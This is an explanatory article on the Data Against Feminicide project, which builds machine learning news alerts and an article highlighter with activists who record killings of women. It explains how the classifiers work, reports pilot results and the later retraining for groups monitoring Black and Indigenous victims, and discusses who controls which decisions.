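# Data Against Feminicide: machine learning tools built with activists who record killings of women

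## Why do activists count killings of women from the news, and what help did they want?

Data Against Feminicide is a research and design project that makes software for people who record killings of women. Most of them are activists or members of civil society groups, mainly in Latin America and the United States, and they find most of their cases in the news. Femicide Watch's *Data against femicide* traces the project to August 2019, when Catherine D'Ignazio, Silvana Fumega and Helena Suárez Val met through a shared interest in these records. They wanted to connect the record-keepers across borders, build tools for gathering cases from media reports, and support efforts to develop common standards.

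Isadora Cruxên is the remaining lead organizer on the list the project gave to Ars Electronica, an Austrian art and technology organization that awarded the project an honorary mention. She studies political mobilization and participatory research methods at Queen Mary University of London. D'Ignazio directs the Data + Feminism Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Fumega had long worked on access to public information and on international measurement, and came to the first meeting from the Latin American Initiative for Open Data.

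Suárez Val was already doing the work that the others hoped to support. According to Femicide Watch's *Feminicido Uruguay* (2023), she began recording killings in Uruguay as part of a collective effort to protest and mourn them in public, and from 2016 she continued independently under the name Feminicidio Uruguay. In *Dwelling with feminicide data* (2025), she recalls starting with a spreadsheet and an online map, which she has lived with daily ever since. She uses the term "strategic datafication" for activists' practice of turning human lives and deaths into data to bring about social change.

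The project has never collected feminicide data itself and instead supports those who do, Fumega explains in the book chapter *Data Against Feminicide*. Each group keeps its own records and decides for itself what belongs in them, so any shared tool has to work for people who disagree about what they are counting.

### Feminicide and the missing numbers

Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women and girls. Interviewed for Reimagining the Internet's *Do You Want to Use Data to Fight for Justice?*, D'Ignazio said it includes killings by intimate partners, relatives, organized crime and clients of sex workers. Courts usually treat each killing as one man's crime. Feminist activists use a single word for all of them to argue that they have common causes, which convicting one man at a time will not remove. The older English word, "femicide", comes from the work of the feminist writers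 Jill Radford and Diana Russell. Latin American activists and scholars introduced *feminicidio* to include the role of the state, which may enable the killings through negligence or complicity. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues cite this emphasis on the state in *News as Data for Activists* as one reason the project chose the word.

The project's approach to data comes from data feminism, which D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein set out in their 2020 book *Data Feminism*. Its seven principles are meant to guide work with data that examines and challenges unequal power. They include considering context and making visible the labor that produces data. The book also discusses missing data, which institutions do not collect or maintain even though they matter to many people, and counterdata, which civil society groups produce to fill or challenge such gaps.

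Official data on feminicide are incomplete. D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022), in *Feminicide and counterdata production*, cite a United Nations estimate that 87,000 women were intentionally killed in 2017, nearly 60 percent of them by partners or relatives. That total includes all intentional killings of women, not only feminicides. Counting feminicides requires knowing the circumstances of each death, which often go unrecorded. *Understudied and underaddressed*, an article on gaps in femicide research, reports that 133 UN member states supply homicide data by the victim's sex, but that four in ten female homicides lack the context needed to classify them, such as the killer's relationship to the victim.

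Almost every Latin American country now has a law on femicide or feminicide, but many of these laws are narrow, which accounts for part of the gap. *Data activism against feminicide* (Cruxên, Jungs de Almeida and D'Ignazio, 2023) notes that legislation may leave out killings of trans women or killings in public places, that officials misclassify deaths, and that states make their records hard to obtain. In Brazil, the monitoring project Uma por Uma documented dozens more gender-related killings than police and judges had classified as feminicides. Checking such figures through public records requests takes time, money and legal expertise. María Salguero, who maintains Mexico's largest public database of feminicides, has called the process a "bureaucratic parade". When the Ni Una Menos ("not one woman less") protests began in Argentina in 2015, a national register was among their central demands.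 D'Ignazio says nobody can really know whether feminicide in the region is rising or falling.

Activists use newspapers because they publish daily and report at least some of the circumstances of a killing. But the reports are poor evidence. They often blame the victim or leave out who she was, they concentrate on capitals and big cities, and the earliest ones contain many errors. Six of the ten groups that D'Ignazio and colleagues interviewed independently traced the stereotypes in news reports to the police, whose own reports are journalists' main source. This makes the press less independent of the state than it may seem, so counterdata drawn from it can share official blind spots, especially when the victim was Black, Indigenous or trans. The activists are aware of these problems and regard their lists as incomplete but useful, and often fuller than anything their governments release.

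### How the groups work

The same 2022 study by D'Ignazio and colleagues, published in *Patterns*, gives the best account of the activists' daily work. Between June and August 2020, the researchers held video interviews with 15 people from ten monitoring projects in Uruguay, the United States, Bolivia, Spain, Brazil and Puerto Rico, which they counted separately from the United States. Each interview was in the activist's native language and lasted between 77 and 115 minutes. The team coded the transcripts by theme, revising the categories as new themes emerged. They deliberately chose a mix of projects, including groups concerned with race, Indigenous identity and anti-LGBT+ violence as well as groups that record all feminicides. A sample like this can show how the work is done and what makes it hard, but not how common each difficulty is among monitoring groups at large. Suárez Val was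 both an interviewee and a co-author, which the paper discloses.

The interviews continued after 2020. The handbook chapter *Human-Centered Computing and Feminicide Counterdata Science* draws on 21 interviews, and *Geographies of missing data*, by D'Ignazio and colleagues, draws on 33 monitoring efforts. By November 2023, Cruxên and colleagues had reported interviews with 41 activists and groups in 18 countries, and a map of more than 180 initiatives worldwide that produce data on gender-related violence.

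Based on the first ten projects, the researchers described activists' work in three successive stages: researching, recording and remembering. Researching means finding possible cases and following them over time. Recording means turning loose information into structured entries. Remembering means honoring each woman as more than an entry, through photographs, songs and posters carried at marches. Groups also publish their data as maps, reports and open databases, hoping to change policy and how the press writes about the killings.

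### One case, from article to spreadsheet row

Suppose a newspaper in a small Uruguayan town reports that police have found a woman dead in her home. The case is invented, but the steps come from the interviews.

Suárez Val might find the article with a query, a string of search words. Her query pairs words for killing ("murder", "stabbed", "lifeless") with words for the victim ("woman", "teenage girl"). It also includes "prostitute" and "man dressed as a woman", because newspapers use those terms and she would miss their stories without them. Writing the query takes judgment and a close knowledge of the press, but running it every day doesn't. Nor does most of the next step, in which she opens result after result and discards deaths in other countries, violent deaths unrelated to gender and further reports of a killing she has already seen.

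Then she must decide whether the death is a feminicide, though the article may not name a suspect or a motive. Many activists keep such cases on hold until more information appears. Suárez Val also follows women who have been seriously injured by a partner or former partner, and adds them if they die. Checking for updates is routine, but deciding when there is enough information takes judgment and depends on the group's own definition of feminicide, which is often deliberately broader than the country's legal one.

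If the case qualifies, she copies the details into her spreadsheet one field at a time: name, age, date, place, method, and relationship to the killer. This is the most mechanical part of the job, though someone has to decide which report to trust when two disagree about the woman's age. She then assigns the case a type. For example, some groups distinguish intimate partner feminicide from linked feminicide, in which the killer murders someone a woman loves in order to hurt her.

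Activists choose which details to record about each killing. Dawn Wilcox, a Texas school nurse who runs Women Count USA, once recorded how many children each woman had, but dropped the field because she thought the women mattered in their own right, not as mothers. The Sovereign Bodies Institute, which records missing and murdered Indigenous people across the Americas, notes whether a killing took place within 50 miles of an extractive industry such as mining.

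Relatives have occasionally asked Suárez Val to take down a social media post about a woman, and she has done so. Cuántas Más, a Bolivian project, took its whole map offline when its members realized it might stigmatize certain regions.

This work takes a lot of time. Salguero spends two to four hours a day scanning media reports, D'Ignazio told Reimagining the Internet, and collects more than 100 details about each case. When the Sovereign Bodies Institute adds a field, its staff must go back through about 4,000 existing entries. Money is also short, since much of the work is voluntary. Of the ten projects in the *Patterns* study, two had ended and one had paused, though D'Ignazio and colleagues do not attribute this to the workload.

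Every interviewee also spoke of the emotional toll of reading about the killings, and many described crying over particular cases or over how many there were. Nerea Novo, of the Spanish project Feminicidio.net, spoke of "secondary trauma", the harm from working with other people's suffering.

### Less labor, with the activists still in charge

Six of the ten groups had already tried automated alerts such as Google Alerts, a free service that emails links to new web pages matching a query. They complained that the alerts took too long to sort, repeated the same stories and turned up little from small local outlets. Wilcox gave up on the alerts and went back to searching by hand. Carmen Castello, who tracks cases in Puerto Rico, did better with printed local papers and the television news.

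When D'Ignazio's team asked activists what would make the work easier, they first said they wanted to talk to one another, so the project began to hold events where they could. The activists also liked the idea of tools that could streamline the work. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, D'Ignazio recalls that the team imagined a system that would find cases, verify them and put them straight into the database. The activists, however, refused full automation. They saw themselves as witnesses and considered the emotional burden an important part of the work.

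Reading about murders wears activists down, but they insist on doing it because of what they think a record is for. In *Counting Feminicide*, D'Ignazio (2024) calls the wider practice restorative/transformative data science, meaning the systematic use of information to heal communities from violence and then to work toward a world without it. Several activists regard entering a woman's details as a way of honoring her. Annita Lucchesi of the Sovereign Bodies Institute said that a place in the database is not justice, but that it gives the dead "a little bit of peace". On that view, a database that filled itself might be accurate and still fail to honor the women in it. The activists saw no such value in sorting through duplicates and irrelevant results, so software could usefully remove those.

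A more practical objection to letting a program make the final decision was that definitions of feminicide vary among laws and among activists, so the program would impose one definition on everyone.

The researchers who conducted the interviews were also designers, so the interviews were not a neutral survey of demand. *Feminicide & machine learning*, a paper from August 2020, when the interviews were just ending, already proposed detecting cases partly by machine to make the research "less gruelling". The activists determined how much of the work to automate. Cruxên and colleagues describe the resulting aim as to "reduce, not replace" the labor of monitoring. The project produced two tools, a browser extension that highlights key details in an article and a system of email alerts.

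The alerts depend on a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. Here, the examples are articles that people have labeled as reporting a relevant killing or not. The classifier learns patterns of wording from them, then scores each new article for how likely it is to be relevant, based only on the text. The system passes on an article only if its score reaches a set threshold.

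Precision and recall measure how well this works. Precision is the share of delivered stories that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant stories that the system delivers. For example, 20 out of 1,000 articles might report a relevant killing. If the system delivers 25 articles and 15 of them are relevant, precision is 60 percent (15 of 25) and recall is 75 percent (15 of 20). With a lower threshold, it might deliver 60 articles, 19 of them relevant, which would raise recall to 95 percent and lower precision to about 32 percent.

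With the lower threshold, an activist has four more relevant stories and 31 more irrelevant ones to read, many of them violent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much she can bear to read and how much she fears missing a death. She may still learn of a killing if the system misses an article about it, because another paper may have covered it. But recall is calculated only from the articles the system examined, so a woman's death that no newspaper reported does not lower it.

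## How does the Email Alerts system work, and which decisions stay with people?

The Email Alerts system examines only articles that match a group's own query. Each group sets up a "project" on a website with its query, one region, one language and delivery settings. The region and language determine which news outlets the system searches, according to Data Against Feminicide's user guide. A group that follows one country's press in two languages therefore needs two projects. Groups can test their search words on recent articles, and the team will help them write the query.

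D'Ignazio described the idea to Reimagining the Internet as "Google Alerts for feminicide". It came out of six co-design sessions with Women Count USA and Feminicidio Uruguay (D'Ignazio, 2021, *What is feminist data science?*). The system differs from Google Alerts mainly in what happens after the search, which Bhargava and colleagues describe in their 2022 paper.

### From the query to the email

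The system can find the invented report of a woman found dead in a small Uruguayan town only if it searches an archive that includes the town's newspaper. The main archive is Media Cloud, an academic project that in 2022 was collecting stories from more than 60,000 online outlets. Media Cloud relies on RSS, a format in which a website lists its newest articles for other programs to read. The team also connected the system to Google Alerts and NewsCatcher, a paid service. It worked with Media Cloud to add outlets that activists were already reading by hand, and groups can email the team to request a missing one. But the system will miss stories from newspapers that publish only as PDFs or only on Facebook.

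If the article is in the archive and matches the query, the system downloads the page and extracts its text and publication date. The classifier then gives the text a score between 0 and 1. By default, the system keeps only articles that score above 0.75.

Another program picks out people's names, dates and ages in the remaining articles. Bhargava and colleagues chose these details because activists look for them when they review a story. The system compares these details, headlines and publication dates to group stories that seem to be about the same killing.

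Finally, the group gets an email with links to the new stories. The group chooses what hour the email arrives and how many articles it contains. Any remaining articles are on a web dashboard, where members can search by headline or date, open the grouped stories and archive those they have finished with.

### How an article's words become a score

For the 2021 pilot, the team used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that something belongs to one of two classes. Dogan (2022), in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, reports that it replaced an earlier model of a type called naive Bayes. In the simplest form of logistic regression for text, each word has a weight, which is positive if the word makes a relevant killing more likely and negative if it makes one less likely. The program adds the weights of the words in an article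 to a fixed starting value. It then converts the total, z, into a probability, p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Higher totals bring it closer to 1, and lower ones bring it closer to 0.

Suppose the starting value is −3 and the weights, which are invented here, are 0.8 for "woman", 2 for "strangled" and 1.6 for "ex-partner". An article with all three words has a total of 1.4 and a score of 0.80, so it passes. A review of a crime film might use the same words, but if "film" has a weight of −2.5, the total falls to −1.1 and the score to 0.25.

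The first report of a real killing, printed before the police name a suspect, might contain "woman" and "strangled" but not "ex-partner". Its total would be −0.2 and its score 0.45, so the system would drop it. The activist would learn of the death only if a later, fuller report passed. Real articles contain hundreds of words, so one missing word rarely affects the score this much, but a short early report gives the classifier fewer words to use.

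With logistic regression, the program sets all the word weights together so that its scores match the labels on the training articles as closely as possible. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately, from how often the word appears in relevant and irrelevant articles. If "knife" and "stabbed" usually appear together, naive Bayes counts much the same evidence twice, while logistic regression can divide the weight between them.

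The default English and Spanish classifiers were each trained on about 400 labeled articles. To gather examples, the lab and a co-design partner used the partner's sample query to find relevant and irrelevant stories. Other activists the team had interviewed sent more.

Four hundred examples is a small number for machine learning, but the task is narrow. The query has already removed most of the news, and reports of killings share a fairly limited vocabulary. A simple model also needs fewer examples than a complex one trained from scratch. On 74 articles that the team had kept out of training, Dogan reports 81 percent accuracy and 93 percent recall, which means the model got 60 articles right and 14 wrong. At that recall, at most five of the errors were relevant articles that the model missed, so at least nine were irrelevant articles that it let through. Activists can discard irrelevant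 articles when they review the alerts, but they don't receive the relevant ones that the model misses.

These results were good enough to start a pilot, though 74 articles is a very small test. The 400 training articles also could not include many examples of every kind of killing, which became a problem for groups that specifically monitor killings of Black or Indigenous women. Relevant articles were far more common in the training set than in the daily news, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three in four news articles with that score are relevant.

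### What two groups receive

The team began keeping detailed logs in 2022, and Bhargava and colleagues used them to compare two projects. Dawn Wilcox's Women Count USA chose a broad query covering national and local news. Mumalá, which monitors femicides in Argentina, searched a much smaller set of outlets. Both used the default classifier for their language.

| | Women Count USA | Mumalá |
|---|---|---|
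| Outlets searched | More than 10,000 | Hundreds |
| Stories matching the query each day | About 15,000 | About 800 |
| Share that the classifier passed | 0.94% | 9% |
| Stories passed each day | Roughly 140 | Roughly 70 |

Women Count USA's query matched about 19 times as many stories as Mumalá's, but only twice as many reached its members. The classifier makes such a broad query practical, since nobody could read 15,000 articles a day. Mumalá's pass rate may have been higher because its search brought in fewer irrelevant stories, not because its classifier was more accurate. The logs don't show how many of the stories that passed reported a relevant killing, so neither percentage measures precision.

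Activists can receive only stories that match their query. If Wilcox removed the word "lifeless" from a query, she would lose every story that matched only through that word, and lowering the classifier's threshold would not bring them back. Adding a word is less risky, because the classifier screens the extra stories.

Changing the threshold can affect the two groups very differently. If a lower threshold let through another 1% of matching stories, Mumalá would get about eight more a day, while Women Count USA would get about 150 more, which would double its reading.

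Grouping reduces the number of separate entries but not the number of stories. If each killing appeared in four newspapers, Women Count USA's 140 stories would become 35 entries. The method is simple and can make mistakes. It may fail to group two reports of one killing if the first does not name the victim. Two killings with similar headlines on the same day may also be grouped together, and an activist who opened only one of the stories would miss a death.

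### The highlighter

The project's second tool, a Chrome extension, helps an activist copy details from an article into her records. It highlights names, places, ages, dates and any words she chooses. She can link it to her spreadsheet or database, which then opens beside the article, according to Data + Feminism Lab's *Data Against Feminicide Highlighter*, the extension's page in the Chrome store. The lab updated the extension in August 2025, and it is available in six languages.

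The highlighter speeds up copying details, but the activist still has to interpret them. For example, it can mark two names in an article, but she has to work out which is the victim's. It also works on articles she found without the alerts, so it does not depend on the classifier. That may be why Dogan found it helped groups in both Latin America and the United States, including some that the alerts served badly.

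### Who decides what

As D'Ignazio told MIT News, a person makes the final decision on whether a case is a feminicide. Many other decisions come before it.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Search words, region and language | The group |
| News outlets | The group can request additions, which depend on the team and Media Cloud |
| Labels on the training articles | The research team and partner groups |
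| Type of model and how to train it | The research team |
| Default threshold and rules for grouping stories | The research team |
| Time and length of the emails | The group |
| Whether a death is a feminicide, and what to record about it | The group |
| Servers and repairs | The research team |

The groups decide what the system looks for and what goes into their own databases, while the research team controls most of the steps in between. Bhargava and colleagues argue that combining a query with a classifier lets both activists and machine learning researchers contribute their expertise, and may reduce the power difference between them. This argument has some support, because a group can use the alerts without a programmer and keeps its own records, so it would lose no data if it stopped using the alerts. Activists also helped build the models. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory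 ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes how participation shaped the work from defining the problem to evaluating the results.

The groups have much less control over the articles they don't see. The classifier discards more than 99 percent of the stories that match Women Count USA's query, so a wrongly rejected article may go unnoticed. A group can look at a sample of its query's matches before the classifier filters them, but checking many articles this way would bring back the sorting the tool was meant to remove.

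The threshold involves a similar problem. Bhargava and colleagues describe it as adjustable, but the user guide lists no setting for it. A group that would rather read more articles than risk missing a death would presumably have to ask the team to lower it. Groups can also tell the team whether the stories they receive are the right ones. The team may use this feedback to improve the model, but the groups cannot retrain it themselves. "Community control" is therefore too strong a term, because the groups can reject any case the system suggests but share control of the search with the people who built it.

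The groups also depend on services that neither they nor the research team fully control. Media Cloud had serious technical problems in late 2021 and early 2022. The alerts delivered no stories for more than three months, and use of the system fell. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that such an outage has ethical consequences for a project that relies on community partnerships.

Other news services could only partly replace Media Cloud if it failed again. In the 2022 logs, Mumalá got about 500 of its 800 daily stories from NewsCatcher, so it could have kept many of them without Media Cloud. Women Count USA got only a few hundred a day from NewsCatcher and about 15,000 from Media Cloud. NewsCatcher also charges for access. Media Cloud has a long-term problem because it relies on RSS feeds, which fewer websites now offer. Its finances improved in 2024, when it won a National Science Foundation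 grant to expand an archive of nearly two billion documents, according to the Data Culture Group, Rahul Bhargava's lab at Northeastern University. Bhargava also co-leads Media Cloud, which should make it easier to coordinate repairs.

The research team at MIT and Northeastern owns the servers that run the alerts. Bhargava and colleagues wrote in 2022 that housing the project in universities raised long-term questions about ownership, governance and responsibility, which they were still discussing. Yuce (2026), in a review of Catherine D'Ignazio's book *Counting Feminicide*, also asks how such infrastructure can outlast academic funding cycles. The code is open source, so another organization could run its own copy. But it would need servers, access to news archives and people to maintain the software, and many of the activist groups already struggle to fund their own work.

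### New languages and other kinds of violence

In 2022 the system served 26 groups, which together ran almost 100 projects and processed about 100,000 stories a day. By 2024 about 40 groups were using it. It first worked in English and Spanish, and the team later added Portuguese and Swahili, working with groups in Brazil and Kenya.

A group can use any of these languages to monitor another part of the world, such as the Portuguese-language press in Angola, but Data Against Feminicide warns that the results may be worse. The Portuguese classifier was trained mostly on Brazilian news, and the Swahili one mostly on news from Kenya and Tanzania. The classifiers may miss forms of feminicide that are less common in those countries, or reports written in a different style.

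Bhargava and D'Ignazio have also extended the method beyond feminicide through the Counterdata Network. Northeastern University says the network's partners track mass shootings, anti-trans violence and arrests of people for reasons related to their pregnancies. According to Omidyar Network's *Introducing the initiatives supported by the Data Empowerment Fund*, a grant from the fund supports the expansion, which is also meant to cover murders of Indigenous land defenders.

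Bhargava told Kuzub in the interview *NULab Faculty Rahul Bhargava on AI for Grassroots Organization* that the team builds a new model for every group, but that groups can share one when their definitions overlap, as those of groups monitoring feminicide in Argentina and Uruguay might. The system now checks the news archives three times a day, and Bhargava said that some partners had cut the time they spend extracting data from six hours to one.

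Custom models give groups more influence over what the classifier detects, since each group helps choose the training articles. They also make the groups more dependent on the researchers, who must train and maintain every new model. *Beyond Keywords*, an undated poster by Ramakrishnan, Magapu and colleagues, describes software that could make this work easier. It lets researchers collect Media Cloud articles, label them together and train their own classifiers, with feminicide as one possible subject. The options include models based on BERT, a language model that interprets each word using the words around it. If activists could use such software themselves, they could take over some of the decisions the research team now makes.

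Bhargava has separately experimented with using large language models to write Media Cloud queries. The Counterdata Network is also trying out automated summaries, which could spare activists from reading some of the violent detail. The alerts described in the user guide use neither. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) still describes the project's two tools as helping activists filter news reports and record cases.

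Summaries would change the activists' work more than the existing filters do. Activists often have to infer from the details of a report that a killing was a feminicide. A summary might repeat the journalist's account but leave out the small detail that would have made an activist doubt it.

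## Whom did the tools help, and whom did they fail?

Seven groups tried the email alerts and the highlighter for eight weeks in spring 2021. Four were in the United States, two in Argentina and one in Uruguay. The research team introduced the tools at a joint session, held a focus group halfway through and met the groups again at the end. The groups also filled in a survey each week.

The three Latin American groups and Women Count USA recorded every feminicide in their regions. The other three US groups monitored racialized feminicide, the project's term for feminicide of women of a particular race or Indigenous identity. The records of one of these groups, the Sovereign Bodies Institute, include two-spirit people, a term some Indigenous North Americans use for people outside the categories of man and woman.

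Survey respondents rated their agreement that the tools had made finding and recording cases that week easier or less taxing, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Dogan reports the average ratings.

| Group | What it monitors | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Women Count USA and the three Latin American groups | All feminicides in a region | 3.86 |
| Black Femicide US | Killings of Black women | 2.83 |
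| African American Policy Forum | Police killings of Black women | 2.75 |
| Sovereign Bodies Institute | Missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people | 2.55 |

The groups with a general focus leaned toward agreement, and the other three scored slightly below the midpoint. Even these low scores may overstate how useful the alerts were, because the question covered both tools and the highlighter had proved useful across the pilot.

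The groups' comments were more divided. Those tracking all feminicides found several cases a week through the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA reported 38 cases in one week, from sources she had never seen. Mujeres de Negro Rosario, which tracks feminicides in Argentina, told Bhargava and colleagues that the tool was "marvelous" and that it saved time and eased the emotional burden.

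An activist at the Sovereign Bodies Institute had the opposite experience: "I'm actually spending more time than usual trawling through potential additions." The doctoral thesis *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (Suresh, 2023) quotes this comment and describes similar frustration at the African American Policy Forum. Suresh was also lead author on the project's work on new models. Results were mixed for Black Femicide US. About four in ten of the articles it received were relevant, and it kept using the alerts after the pilot.

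### Why the alerts failed some groups

Part of the problem was that the team had trained the English classifier to separate feminicides from other news. Even a perfect version would have sent the Sovereign Bodies Institute every feminicide that matched its query. If two in every hundred of those killings involved an Indigenous woman, the group would have had to read about 98 others to find those two. A model trained on the group's own definition of a relevant case can fix this.

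Dogan suggests that the training data also included too few articles about Black and Indigenous women. Journalists often write about these victims differently, so a model trained mostly on coverage of other women may score their stories too low. An activist group would then miss relevant stories as well as receive irrelevant ones. More representative training examples should help with this problem too.

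The search query may also have contributed to the poor results. The groups added search terms during the pilot, but the results stayed poor. Adding "Indigenous" as an alternative search term brings in more stories without removing any. But a query that requires the word misses every report that leaves out the victim's Indigenous identity, and a better classifier cannot recover those reports.

Many reports leave out the victim's race or Indigenous identity, and some describe a trans woman as a man. A classifier that reads only the article cannot reliably supply the missing facts. Software could guess race from a name or photograph, but Suresh considers such methods ethically fraught. Training on misgendered reports could also lead the model to reject reports of trans women's killings.

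Brazilian researchers have found the same gap. *Relatório Anual de Feminicídios no Brasil 2025* (Mariano, Bertasso and Dias, 2026), the annual report of a feminicide monitor at the State University of Londrina, notes that written news does not always give a victim's race, ethnicity, class or sexual orientation, and that official records have similar gaps. A system could send activists stories where the victim's identity is unclear and let them investigate, but they would then have more to read.

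The classifiers cannot find deaths that nobody reported. The pilot groups raised the lack of coverage of racialized victims, and Dogan notes that some groups rely heavily on social media for this reason. Other deaths appear in the press, but many Black and Indigenous outlets publish only in formats that the archive misses. Engineers could add some of these formats. Activists need other records to find deaths that the press did not report. The Londrina monitor, for example, checks its list against Brazil's national public security database and adds the cases it missed.

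### Training models for a narrower purpose

After the pilot, the Sovereign Bodies Institute and the African American Policy Forum agreed to keep working with the team on new models. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* presents this work, and Suresh's thesis includes a version of the paper with detailed results.

The two groups sent articles from their own databases as examples of relevant cases, and the team reused articles from the original training set as irrelevant examples. When the team ran the new models on live news, it found that they could identify the general subject but not the kind of victim. The police model returned many stories about officers killing Black men or police investigating crimes committed by other people. The model for the Sovereign Bodies Institute returned news about the movement for missing and murdered Indigenous women, such as the creation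 of a task force, that didn't report a specific case.

Few of the irrelevant examples involved police violence, so the model could tell them from the relevant ones by words about police violence alone, without learning anything about the victim. The team therefore collected irrelevant articles that more closely resembled the relevant ones. For the African American Policy Forum, it took articles about police killings of Black men from datasets including those of *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*, and added live news articles that the model had misclassified. For the Sovereign Bodies Institute, it gathered stories about Indigenous men who had been killed or gone missing, and articles that mentioned the movement but no specific victim.

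Next, the team gave every article two labels. In the police dataset, one label recorded whether the story involved police violence and the other whether it reported a feminicide. Of the 742 articles, 249 covered both, 168 only police violence, 189 only feminicide and 136 neither. Under the old scheme, the other 493 would have counted as equally irrelevant, though 357 of them met one of the group's two criteria.

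The two labels made a hybrid model possible, meaning two classifiers combined to find a specific kind of case. The first learns from all the articles and estimates the probability that a story involves police violence. The second learns only from the police violence stories and estimates the probability that such a story reports a feminicide. The system multiplies the results:

P(police feminicide) = P(police violence) × P(feminicide, given police violence)

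Some invented scores show how the filter works. An article about an officer shooting a woman might score 0.95 on the first classifier and 0.90 on the second, for a product of about 0.86. A story about an officer shooting a man might score 0.95 and 0.10, for a product of about 0.10. A story about police arriving after a husband has killed his wife might score 0.20 and 0.90, for a product of 0.18. With the default threshold of 0.75, only the first story would pass. Even a story with two fairly confident scores of 0.85 would narrowly fail, because multiplying them gives 0.72.

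The two classifiers represent text differently. Word counts worked best for police violence, since the articles tend to mention officers and particular kinds of force. Counts are less useful for identifying who killed whom, because reports of a woman killing a man and of a man killing a woman can contain much the same words. For feminicide, the team got better results from Universal Sentence Encoder, an existing language model that turns a text into 512 numbers and partly accounts for how the words relate to one another.

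Neither classifier detects whether the victim was Black. The team did not label race because most of the articles gave too little information. The model therefore treats a white woman killed by police as a match, even though the African American Policy Forum would not record her in this database. The other hybrid's Indigenous examples came mainly from stories that explicitly mentioned missing and murdered Indigenous women, so it may miss a death reported without that phrase.

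### Test scores and the inbox

The team tested the designs by dividing each set of articles into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, then repeating this until every part had been used for testing. The scores below measure how well each model ranked relevant articles above irrelevant ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about a third on these datasets.

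| Design | Police killings | Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.881 | 0.894 |
| Hybrid, both parts trained on all articles | 0.902 | 0.913 |
| Hybrid, second part trained only on the group's subject | 0.921 | 0.920 |

The hybrids did only slightly better on both datasets. A single classifier trained on the new articles already scored close to 0.9, so the improvement since the pilot may come more from better training examples than from the hybrid design. The team did not compare the designs on live news, which would have helped settle this.

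The best hybrid model for each group was run on live news in December 2021, using the group's own query and choice of outlets. The police model returned 37 results over 18 days, 12 of which described Black women killed by police. The other model returned 20 results over 15 days. Seventeen concerned missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls or two-spirit people, and ten of those described specific cases.

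Precision was therefore 32 percent for police killings and 50 percent for the Sovereign Bodies Institute's cases. The general model had returned almost nothing relevant for either group during the two-month pilot. The trial kept the groups' search settings, so the new models probably account for much of the improvement. But the samples are so small that, by a standard statistical estimate, the police model's long-run precision could be anywhere from about 20 to 49 percent.

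Both models also sent fewer than three results a day, so even the irrelevant ones would not have taken long to read. But a short list can mean that the model is missing cases. Suresh reports no recall for the live trial, and the 37 results don't show how many killings the police model rejected.

In the five-part test, 99 of the police model's 100 highest-ranked articles were relevant. Live results were much worse, mainly because relevant stories made up a third of the test articles but are very rare in the daily news. A model that makes few mistakes on such a test can still send more irrelevant stories than relevant ones when it has to judge thousands of irrelevant articles.

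The team added 30 of the mistakes the model had made on live news to the police training set, including coverage of the trial of Kim Potter, a female officer who killed a Black man, Daunte Wright. The retrained model scored 6 percent lower in testing, but the test had become harder, and the model made fewer new mistakes on live news.

The pilot classifier's results on 74 articles, 81 percent accuracy and 93 percent recall (the share of relevant articles it accepted), are also a poor guide to what activists received. If half of those articles were relevant, accuracy would be the average of recall and the share of irrelevant articles the classifier rejected. That share would then be 69 percent, and the classifier would have accepted the other 31 percent of irrelevant articles.

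At that rate, Women Count USA would have received more than 4,500 irrelevant stories a day from the 15,000 that matched its query, but the live system passed only about 140 stories in all. A different mix of test articles would not explain the gap. With 14 errors in 74 articles, the classifier let through at least 19 percent of the irrelevant ones, which would still mean some 2,800 a day.

The test was probably harder than the daily work. Most of the irrelevant training articles described other crimes, which can closely resemble a feminicide, while a broad query also brings in stories that are much easier to reject. The cutoff may matter too, since researchers usually calculate accuracy at 0.5 and the alerts use 0.75. If Dogan's test used the lower cutoff, that would explain some of the gap, but the live system's recall would then probably be below 93 percent.

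The team could check this using the groups' own records. At the end of a year, it could search the archive for articles about each killing in Women Count USA's database and count how many the classifier had rejected. The published work does not include such a count.

### How far to trust the pilot

The pilot provides good evidence that the alerts helped groups tracking all feminicides, but it cannot show by how much. The researchers who ran it had built the tools, and the groups judged the benefits themselves. The pilot had no comparison group, and Dogan gives no count of hours worked or cases found without the alerts. To help measure the benefit, each group could have searched by hand in some weeks and used the alerts in others, recording its hours and new cases each time.

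Two of the four satisfied groups, Women Count USA and Suárez Val's Feminicidio Uruguay, were the ones that had co-designed the system, so it isn't surprising that the tools suited them. The praise from Argentina is better evidence that the tools could suit other groups.

Language also complicates the comparison, because only one general project, Women Count USA, used the English classifier. It was satisfied, and the three specialized groups that used the classifier were not. The results of the later retraining make it more likely that the difference in satisfaction came from what the groups monitored.

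Politeness toward the researchers could have raised the scores, but it does not easily explain why some groups were pleased and others openly critical. Women Count USA and Black Femicide US kept using the alerts afterward, which busy activists had little reason to do if the tool only wasted their time. The two least satisfied groups stayed as research partners, which shows trust in the team more than satisfaction with the tool.

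For eight weeks, those two groups also received alerts that gave them more irrelevant deaths to read about, and they then supplied articles to help fix the models. The team tried to spare them further work by checking the new models itself before asking them to begin another two-month trial. That trial was still under way when Suresh described it, and its results do not seem to have been published. The December figures therefore reflect the team's judgment of what was relevant, not the groups'.

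### Brazil, Kenya and newer models

The project has since trained models with more groups, but it has published much less about how well they work. From 2023, it worked with five Brazilian organizations to label articles, design the tools and try out the models. Ars Electronica lists them as Néias, Fórum Cearense de Mulheres, Lupa Feminista, a working group on feminicide in Bahia, and LESFEM, the laboratory behind the Londrina monitor. The project's account describes rounds of feedback from these groups but gives no accuracy, precision or recall for the Portuguese model.

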